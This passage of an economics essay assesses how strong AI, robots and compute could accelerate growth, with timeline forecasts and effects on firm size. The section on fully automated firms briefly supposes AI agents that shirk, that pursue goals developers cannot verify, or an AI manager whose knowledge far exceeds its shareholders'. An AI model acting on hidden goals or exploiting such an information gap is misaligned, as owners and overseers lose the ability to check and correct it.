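When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the US. If the same range applied to thinking and physical work, unlimited thinking would multiply output by between 2.1 and about 460. We can't say how much physical work would limit output without a much better measurement of the elasticity.

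Workers can also change jobs. If AI takes over the thinking and the 60% of workers who did it move to physical work, P rises to 2.5 and output to 6.25. If robots take over the physical work instead and those workers move to thinking, output rises to 2.8. More generally, when people must still do a fraction f of all tasks and everyone moves to those tasks, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If a tenth of tasks are left and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. With no substitution, the factor is 1/f, which is how Binder gets twentyfold production when people still do one task in twenty.

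These factors assume unlimited AI on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. The formula also leaves out the time workers would need to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

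### Strong AI without capable robots

In a world with strong AI but no capable robots, machines do the research, design and management, and people do all the manual work. In the worked example, output rises by a factor of 2.5 to 6.25 and then levels off. Research could keep output growing beyond that point, because better technology lets the same number of people produce more each year.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' growth models and concludes that automating research may not produce explosive growth by itself, mainly because the returns to research, r, are far lower for the economy as a whole than for software. A well-known estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts r for the whole economy at about one third. At that value, cumulative research effort must grow eightfold for technology to double. If machines do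 the research and their number grows in proportion to output, doubling technology only doubles the number of researchers, so each doubling takes about four times as long as the one before.

Technology can still grow steadily if the population does. With r at one third, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%, which is too slow to count as a singularity.

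In the first few years, however, research effort could grow many times over before diminishing returns offset that growth. If an AI researcher needs as much compute as one estimate gives for the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The US spends less than 2% of its GDP on information-processing equipment, so it could buy far more before running short of people to build it.

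There are also reasons to think r would be higher for machines. As more people have gone into research, the average researcher has probably become less able, but a laboratory can run any number of copies of its best model. One study that corrects for this decline puts r at about three fifths. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can. But some discoveries may depend on information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as how a new material behaves after years of use, and adding researchers would not produce that information sooner.

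Another possible limit is how much research can happen at once. Suppose technology grows by 3% × R/(R + 2) a year, where R is the number of researchers relative to today. Growth is now 1%. Doubling the researchers raises it to 1.5%, but a thousand times as many can't raise it above 3%, because experiments still have to follow one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard growth models for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. The article still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but on weaker evidence than supporters of that view usually claim. Historical data can't easily settle the matter, because Bloom and colleagues could measure only the ratio of how much extra researchers help to how fast ideas get harder to find, and both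 could be large or both small.

The need for profit might also limit automated research. A company develops a new product partly because it expects to sell it for some years before a rival makes a better one. If innovations arrived every week, that period would almost disappear, and companies would have little reason to pay for the research. In some models, this keeps growth from rising at all. The argument seems weaker for research that governments fund, or that a company does to improve its own AI.

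A world with AI but no robots may not last long, if Binder is right that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. Binder reasons that some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already require spatial reasoning, real-time control and predicting how objects will move. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that the acceleration might be temporary if research stayed the only automated activity, but that automated researchers would probably soon work out how to automate the rest.

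Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure about robots, and consider slow progress in physical tasks one of the more compelling reasons why growth might not become explosive. Even if AI solved the control problem at once, building the first tens of millions of robots would still take several years in Binder's own model. For those years at least, strong AI would have to rely mostly on people for physical work.

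### Capable robots without strong AI

The number of self-copying machines can keep growing without new discoveries. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek use, output is A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is how many machines each one can build in a year. If each machine adds half a machine a year after wear and tear, the stock grows by 50% a year, however many machines there are. Even if ideas get harder to find, the billionth machine is no harder to build than the first, as long as there are enough materials. If research also raises A, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

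Trammell and Korinek's firmest result is that, under almost all standard assumptions, machines that can replace labour in production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Scarce land and minerals weaken the effect but don't remove it. In a model with a fixed supply of natural resources, the steady growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. That share is now about two thirds, so technology growing at 1% a year gives total growth of 1.5%. If machines did all the work, and capital earned 95% of income and natural resources 5%, the same technological progress would give growth of 20% a year.

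Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion for AI workers running on computer chips, assuming no technological progress. They estimate that the hardware and electricity to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 if the software were as efficient as the brain. Output would then grow by more than 30% a year if society invested at least a fifth of it, as many countries already do. But if doing a brain's work took ten times as much compute, that growth would require society to invest all its output. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

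Both results are about machines that can replace every kind of worker. Capable robots without strong AI would replace welders and lorry drivers but not engineers, buyers or site managers. In the worked example, unlimited physical work raised output by only 1.7 to 2.8 times, a fairly small one-time increase.

How far industry could grow without strong AI depends largely on whether more factories require more human thinking. People can design a motor once and use the drawings in any number of factories, but someone has to survey the ground for each new mine and find out why each new smelter has stopped. If people have to do one-twentieth of the work of heavy industry, production that doubled every year would reach its limit, twenty times the starting level, in a little over four years. Growth would then slow to the pace at which people could train more engineers or simplify the designs.

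People might also gain little from the growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires people. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in making consumer goods is exactly 1, and machines have a weight of one third, then consumption grows by about 14% a year when the stock of machines grows by 50% a year. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption soon depends on how much more productive workers become, however many machines there are.

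It is hard to imagine robots doing every physical job without broadly capable AI, because some of those jobs also require reasoning. To repair an unfamiliar pump in a flooded cellar, for example, a robot would have to work out what is wrong with it. Robots need much less judgement in factories designed for them, so it is easier to believe in a world where excellent robots do planned work and people handle unexpected problems.

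### Vast compute without either

Compute has already become abundant once without replacing people, so there is historical evidence for this case. The economist William Nordhaus looked for three signs that information technology was about to drive growth by itself: a rising growth rate, a rapid increase in computers' share of all capital, and a much larger share of national income going to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that he found neither of the first two, and at most a modest increase in capital's share of income that other causes could easily explain. Updating the figures to 2025 does not change the result.

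The bottleneck formula suggests why. If calculation accounts for 2% of the economy's tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited calculation raises output by 1/0.98, or about 2%. If it accounts for 10%, output rises by about 11%. To raise output much further, computers have to take over tasks they couldn't do before, which requires new software.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measured a similar gap in major sectors of the US economy. In their preliminary estimates, the productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than all other productivity. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks left to people are weak links that hold back the whole economy, however fast the machines improve.

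Official statistics miss many of the benefits of computing, such as free search engines and encyclopedias, but the missing amount seems small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. Vast compute alone would therefore probably raise the level of output slightly, but not its long-run growth rate, unless it helps someone develop strong AI.

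### How research in one field speeds up another

AI is unlikely to automate one activity completely and leave all the others untouched. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which progress and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which better software and chips supply more research labour to every field, and an economic one, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

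A simple version with three fields shows how such a condition works. Let r be the returns to research in a field and f the share of that field's research that AI does. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, growth accelerates when

r(software)·f(software) + r(chips)·f(chips) + r(other)·f(other)/(1−α) > 1

The first two terms represent the technological loop, and the third represents the economic loop. The third term's divisor contains α, the weight of capital in production, because higher output also pays for more machinery, which raises output again.

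If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the condition is that software returns exceed 1. If AI also does 5% of the research in the other two fields, chips contribute 0.25, because their returns have been about 5. All other technology contributes 0.025, assuming its returns and α are both one third. Software then needs returns of only about 0.73 instead of 1, and nearly all of that reduction comes from chips.

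The full model gives a similar result. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. If this is right, strong AI does not need radical robotics to start an explosion, but it may need small contributions from fields where humans still do most of the work.

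The six-year estimate is less certain than the condition. It measures the time until the model reaches a mathematical infinity, and it relies on trends from a period when people did most of the research. Growth models of this kind also usually assume that adding researchers can speed up progress without limit, which Epoch AI disputes. 5% automation in a chip laboratory may be harder to reach than it sounds if the remaining work has to wait for test production.

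### The case for modest growth

Most economists expect far less than any of this. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known estimate. It starts from Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI made a tenth of all work 15% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 1.5%.

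Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity from studies of which tasks AI can do and how much it helps. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* cites a study suggesting that about 20% of US job tasks might be exposed to AI. But companies will not find it worth automating every task that AI could do. Acemoglu concludes that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, about what the US economy has normally added every six months since 1947.

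Even that could be too high, because the early studies covered easily learned tasks with answers anyone can check. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI has less to learn from and should save less. Jaffe and Sherburn's test somewhat supports this, since two models seemed to do worse without a score for each experiment.

History also supports the economists who expect modest growth. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without causing explosive growth. As machines take over some tasks, new tasks appear, and activities that are hard to automate take up a growing share of spending. Trammell and Korinek mention a 2025 study of language models that found only modest gains in productivity.

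Binder replies that Acemoglu's estimate in effect assumes AI will not improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years. Forecasts of slow growth that assume full automation will not happen may still be correct, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats that assumption as a claim about technology, not economics.

The reply is a good one because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. If AI did all work at a tenth of the cost, multiplying the share of work affected (100%) by the cost saving (90%) would give a gain of 90%, but output from the same resources would rise tenfold. The calculation also leaves out machines that build more machines, which produce most of the growth in Binder's model. Acemoglu's figure can still be a reasonable estimate for a decade in which AI helps with some tasks and people do the rest, and Binder has not shown that the coming decade will be different.

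Slow growth now would be weak evidence about later growth. In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move to whatever tasks are left, output grows by 2% in the first year if AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year. Growth reaches 4% a year when half the tasks remain, 23% in the year after only a tenth remain, and 56% in the year after only a twentieth remain. If AI instead takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at 2%. The two paths are almost identical for the first decade.

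Automation could also reach the last tasks so slowly that growth never becomes explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a ten-thousandfold rise in output spread over 80 years would be growth of about 12% a year, below their threshold for explosive growth. They think a delay of 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible case. In 2023 they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They also warned against trusting that figure too much, because it relies on growth models in conditions far outside the data economists have tested them on.

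## When each cause is expected, and how fast it would work

A forecast of a singularity needs to cover both when its cause will begin to act and how fast society will change after that. The two are largely independent. Strong AI could arrive in 2027 and take thirty years to transform the economy, or arrive in 2060 and transform it in two. The starting date can also mean several things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes the date when someone builds a system with a given ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Forecasters who seem to disagree by ten years may be dating different events.

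### How long each loop takes

A feedback loop can run only as fast as its output can be turned into new input. In the software loop, each new AI model takes about three months to train, which Davidson and colleagues think nearly rules out the overnight intelligence explosion described in older writing. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues cite a model of the process in which takeoff lasts months, even with very aggressive assumptions.

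The chip technology loop is slower. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but needs much longer to print enough of them to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and when output doubles every year, each year's production is about as large as everything made before it. A new design therefore takes about a year to match the existing stock, or less if the owners reserve the new chips for their largest training runs. A better chipmaking machine takes longer still, because someone has to build and install it before it prints anything.

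The chip production loop has to wait for new factories, which take years to build. Robot production would also start slowly. A developer that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but Forethought estimates that the makers of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce the first few million. After that, the number of robots might double about once a year. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Forethought's guess for robot technology is one to four years.

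All these delays could shrink as AI finds quicker ways to train models and build factories. Effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes three years. Davidson and colleagues treat doubling every day as a theoretical maximum, and at that rate the same increase would take ten days.

It is also uncertain how long people would take to hand over the research to AI. Davidson and colleagues measure this from when adding 1% more AI researchers speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1% more people, to when it speeds up progress nine-tenths as much. They think this could take anything from months to decades, and that progress could become twice or a hundred times as fast during that time.

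### The odds of acceleration and the room for it

| Loops in operation | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About 12 |
| Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | About 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years | About 90% | About 23 |

The delays are based on records of training runs, chip sales and construction. The odds are the personal judgements of Davidson and colleagues, who think the chances are lower once regulation and conflict are taken into account.

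The odds given by Davidson and colleagues also imply that the software and chip technology loops tend to succeed or fail together. They give the software loop a 50% chance of accelerating on its own and the chip technology loop 65%. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be 82.5%, and the two loops running together would be at least that likely to accelerate. Their estimate for the pair is only 75%. A link between the loops is reasonable, since thinking might turn out to be a poor substitute for experiments in both fields.

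Estimates of the room for growth combine physics with guesswork. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that developers first reach top human ability with a training run of 10^29 operations, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore provide five orders of magnitude, and they add seven more for improvements beyond it. Their summary rounds the total to 13. The estimate of six orders of magnitude for chips is firmer because it comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy ordinary computation needs to erase a bit. Only about two of the six are possible with the present type of chip. Chip production adds five more if it uses the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and another nine if it captures everything the sun emits.

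An explosion that used up all the room for growth on Earth would be short. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, 23 orders of magnitude of growth would take 23 years, or a little over two if progress became ten times as fast.

### Three scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual, a bumpy and a rapid scenario, but give no dates. To compare them, suppose that AI takes over all research at the leading AI laboratories at the start of 2028.

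In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to make progress accelerate. Effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, as before. Robots start building chip factories in 2030, and the first ones open in 2034. Each round of construction is quicker than the last. By about 2040, after more than a decade of warning for anyone watching, progress is far faster than anything people have seen.

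In the bumpy scenario, software becomes a thousand times as efficient by the end of 2028, a gain that would have taken about six years at the usual threefold a year. Then the easy improvements run out. Progress in 2029 and 2030 depends on new chips, so it slows, and many people conclude that the explosion is over. Rapid progress resumes in about 2033, when the first factories built by robots open.

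In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold between January and September 2028. The resulting AI finds ways to build robots and chip factories in months, and the new plants open in 2029, while the software is still improving.

These scenarios differ mostly in how far software can go before it needs more hardware. A large stock of idle chips would make any of them start more abruptly. Davidson and colleagues note that people have done little planning for the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and extensive construction.

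### How older forecasts have done

People have been predicting when the singularity will happen for more than a century, and two of the early dates have already passed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the historian Henry Adams, who took the rate at which coal extraction doubled and applied it to human thought. In 1909 Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

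In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit is still four years away. His forecast has held up better than those of Adams, who extrapolated coal, and von Foerster, who extrapolated population. This may be because Vinge extrapolated computer hardware, which machine intelligence at least depends on.

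Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045. He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a faster-improving one always replaces it, so overall growth stays exponential. Events so far can neither confirm nor rule out his date. It used to seem early and now seems late, at least to professional AI forecasters.

Hanson's eras of growth are a better guide to how fast a new era would grow than to when it would begin. The doubling time of world output fell about 250-fold when farming replaced hunting and about 140-fold when industry replaced farming. If the next era shortened it by a similar factor, the 6.3-year doubling time Hanson fitted to the industrial era would fall to between 9 and 16 days. In 2000 he suggested that world output could be doubling every two weeks or less within the next century.

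The starting figure of 6.3 years looks too short. It implies growth of almost 12% a year, but the world economy has been growing by 3 or 4%, which doubles output in about twenty years. Starting from twenty years, the same two ratios give a doubling every 30 to 51 days. This is close to the monthly doubling that Hanson derived separately from how fast factories can copy their own equipment. But two earlier transitions are very little evidence, and they barely help predict which decade the next one would begin in.

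In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. These answers are now three years old, and they are so unstable that they are useful mainly as a record of how opinion is changing.

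### What METR's time horizons measure

Recent forecasts rely less on opinion and more on tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published on 20 November. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

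If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it would do so in mid-2030. Neither date shows when AI could replace a researcher. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a laboratory's programmers, or whether any finite one would be.

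The measurements are also rough for the longest tasks. The version of the test that METR used in January 2026 had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this was much too low, evidently because of a few months of fast progress. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

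Time horizons are a poor guide to how well AI does work that a computer cannot check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit how companies train the models, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

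### How the same models do on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares METR's tests with records from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, rather than METR's usual 50%, the models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the tests gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also calculates that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

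The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore somewhere near three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled people, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That difference in speed alone could account for most of the gap at 50%, but not for a gap of 33 or 41 times.

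OpenAI's figures show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At that modest level of success, the length of task more than doubled in seven months. People were still central to the research, and the agents' results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

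So the tests overstate what AI can do without help in a real laboratory, and more so when the work has to be reliable. They show the direction of change better than the current level of ability.

### From a faster laboratory to a date

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, moved forecasters more than any other evidence in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's index of ability, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with roughly 80% of the speed-up, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered the polls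 very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

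The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used the METR figure to estimate dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They call an AI system at that level a superhuman AI researcher.

| What they extrapolated | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
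|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up of research per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this system in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

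The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same few figures from Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given under a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR then reported. Eli Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that happened to match the speed-up and took their date from those. If the model was wrong about the past three months because its structure is wrong, the runs they kept may predict the next twelve months no better. In August the same group had written that its dates had hardly changed, but by November Lifland had moved his central estimate from about 2030 to 2027.

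Others who take the danger seriously are more cautious. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility but not clearly the most likely year, because people still supply the judgement about what to try, and METR found in its own tests that the models were weakest at this.

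### Physical work comes later

Predicted dates for automating physical work are rarer and vaguer. Forethought gives no year, but expects machines to take over physical work after intellectual work, partly because physical jobs are more varied and real materials cause problems that don't arise in software.

If makers ship about half a million humanoids in 2030, as market researchers expect, and the world needs 100 million new robots a year before machines do most physical work, annual production would have to double between seven and eight times. That would take until roughly 2038 if production doubled every year, or 2040 if it doubled every 16 months, the pace in current forecasts.

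Strong AI could shorten this. Car factories make roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and an AI able to redesign their production lines might convert many of those lines to making robots. In Binder's model, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years of full automation. If AI could do all intellectual work by 2028, robots could plausibly start building most new robots in the early to mid-2030s. If AI took until 2035 to reach that point, the whole schedule would shift later by the same amount.

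### When ability is ahead of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because a machine that can do a job has little effect until people put it to work. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people begin to use them, but the large gains come only when organisations rearrange their work around the new tools. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to rebuild plants that had been laid out around a central steam engine. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

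Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying a tool and depending on it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Unreliability is part of the reason for the hesitation to depend on it. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a person about 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicted that results like this would not by themselves persuade American companies to hand over control.

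This argument is good for hospitals and banks but much weaker for the software loop, because an AI laboratory is its own customer and can change how it works without anyone else's permission. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months.

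Slow adoption matters more for chips and robots, where the work is spread over many companies. Davidson and colleagues note that much chipmaking knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices at firms that do not build AI, so AI developers have little data to train on. Mines, power companies and building firms have even less in common with an AI laboratory. But new companies can start with automated plants instead of converting old ones, so a few determined companies could matter more than the average firm's reluctance. In Binder's model, even a tiny automated sector soon pays for its own growth.

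Put together, the delays, forecasts and obstacles suggest a rough timetable. The dates assume that nobody imposes a long pause.

| | Strong AI | Sudden growth in compute | Radical robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely start | AI takes over AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s | Fast growth is already under way; a sudden jump probably has to wait for AI that improves chips or software | Several years after strong AI, so the early 2030s at the soonest |
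| Shortest delay | About three months to train a model, less for later adjustments | Weeks to begin printing a new chip, about a year to match the existing stock | About a year to double the robots and factories, after several years to build the first millions |
| What would slow it | Too little compute for experiments, poor judgement about what to try | Construction times, electricity, scarce chipmaking machines, nervous investors | Permits, unreliable robots, shortages of chips, slow adoption by industry |
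| Early sign | AI chooses research directions that experts would have chosen, and completes day-long tasks in real laboratories | The stock of AI chips doubles in well under a year, or chip factories open within two years of the decision to build | Factories that make robot parts run for months without staff |

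## What each cause would do to corporations

The economist Ronald Coase's theory of why companies do some work themselves and buy the rest is the usual starting point for predicting how machines would change companies. A car maker, for example, can make its own seats or buy them from another company. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work separately on a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices, bargain, and draw up a contract each time. It is also hard to write a contract for work whose details will become clear only later. Employment avoids most of this, because a worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for pay.

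Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He thought managers become less efficient and make more mistakes as they organise more kinds of work in more places. A firm therefore grows until handling one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as handling it on the market.

Companies struggle to grow largely because of problems with hiring, supervision and the spread of knowledge. Good workers are scarce and take years to train. Managers can watch only a few people closely, and those people have their own goals. Experienced staff also know much that they can't easily explain, so a lesson learned in one department may never reach another. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that these obstacles seem specific to humans and need not apply to AI. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not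 to shirk.

### Copied workers and a central manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company in which AI does all the work and management. His argument starts from the fact that software can be copied. Once a company has one AI engineer as good as its best human engineer, another costs only the compute to run it. Copying also makes expensive training worthwhile. If training an AI engineer costs $1 billion and the company runs 100,000 copies, the training costs $10,000 per copy.

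A company could copy whole teams in the same way, including the working relationships that made them successful. Patel also imagines copies of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and handling every negotiation. A central version would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned, so that a lesson from one customer conversation would reach the whole company. Because the central version's decisions could be worth billions, Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for it.

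Such a company could also copy its best divisions. A car maker, for example, could start a copy of its excellent battery division in another industry, whereas a division staffed by humans loses much of what made it good when its people leave. In Hadfield and Koh's model, firms merge or split according to the cost of keeping many skills in one firm. As that cost falls and different markets come to need similar skills, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones.

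Patel doesn't think this has to end with a single firm. Internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that supplied everything to itself could stop meeting customers' needs without anyone in it noticing. He also expects a worse conflict between managers and owners, because the AI manager would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know almost nothing. He is only 25% sure that this overall account is roughly right.

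Patel's least convincing claim is that employees and the company would no longer have conflicting goals. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can't be sure what goals a trained AI system is pursuing. Copies would agree with one another, but an error in the model behind 30,000 copies would affect every department, whereas the errors of 30,000 human managers partly cancel out.

### Why cheap agents might make firms smaller

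AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent can bargain with many suppliers at once and keep going for months. The researchers expect this to change what companies make themselves and what they buy, but they do not say that firms will shrink.

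*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts smaller firms in some industries. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of business. Connecting 100 suppliers' systems directly to one another takes 4,950 connections. With a common standard, each supplier connects once, so they need only 100. Earlier attempts at such standards often failed because a small change in one supplier's data format broke the connection, but language models can translate between formats.

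The remaining cost is checking the work. Klein and Wieczorek's prediction holds only if checking a job that passes through ten suppliers costs less than ten times as much as checking a job done by one. They expect small specialists to do best where knowledge changes quickly and customers can switch suppliers easily. In manufacturing and other capital-intensive industries, they think firms may merge instead.

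Coase anticipated this disagreement in a footnote about the telephone. Most inventions reduce the costs of both running a firm and using a market, so their effect on firm size depends on which cost they reduce more. Suppose using the market costs m dollars per task, and organising the nth task inside a firm costs c·n dollars. The firm adds tasks until c·n = m, so it organises m/c tasks.

| | Market cost per task | Cost of organising the nth task inside | Tasks inside the firm |
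|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 | 10 cents × n | 1,000 |
| AI cuts both costs by 90% | $10 | 1 cent × n | 1,000 |
| AI cuts market costs by 90%, internal costs by 50% | $10 | 5 cents × n | 200 |
| AI cuts market costs by 50%, internal costs by 90% | $50 | 1 cent × n | 5,000 |

Nobody has measured how much strong AI would reduce companies' internal costs or market costs. Patel's central manager reduces internal costs most where a company learns things that outsiders can't buy. General Motors could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's driving data and the model trained on it. Agents reduce market costs most where a buyer can check the work quickly, but they may also raise some of those costs. Shahidi and colleagues mention job markets, where AI-written applications can flood employers and make the right candidate harder to find.

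Responsibility for mistakes favours larger firms. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a company that uses an AI system's output has to be able to defend it, whoever produced it. A car maker that bought its braking software from fifty small AI firms would still have to recall the cars if the brakes failed, so it might reasonably prefer to write the software itself.

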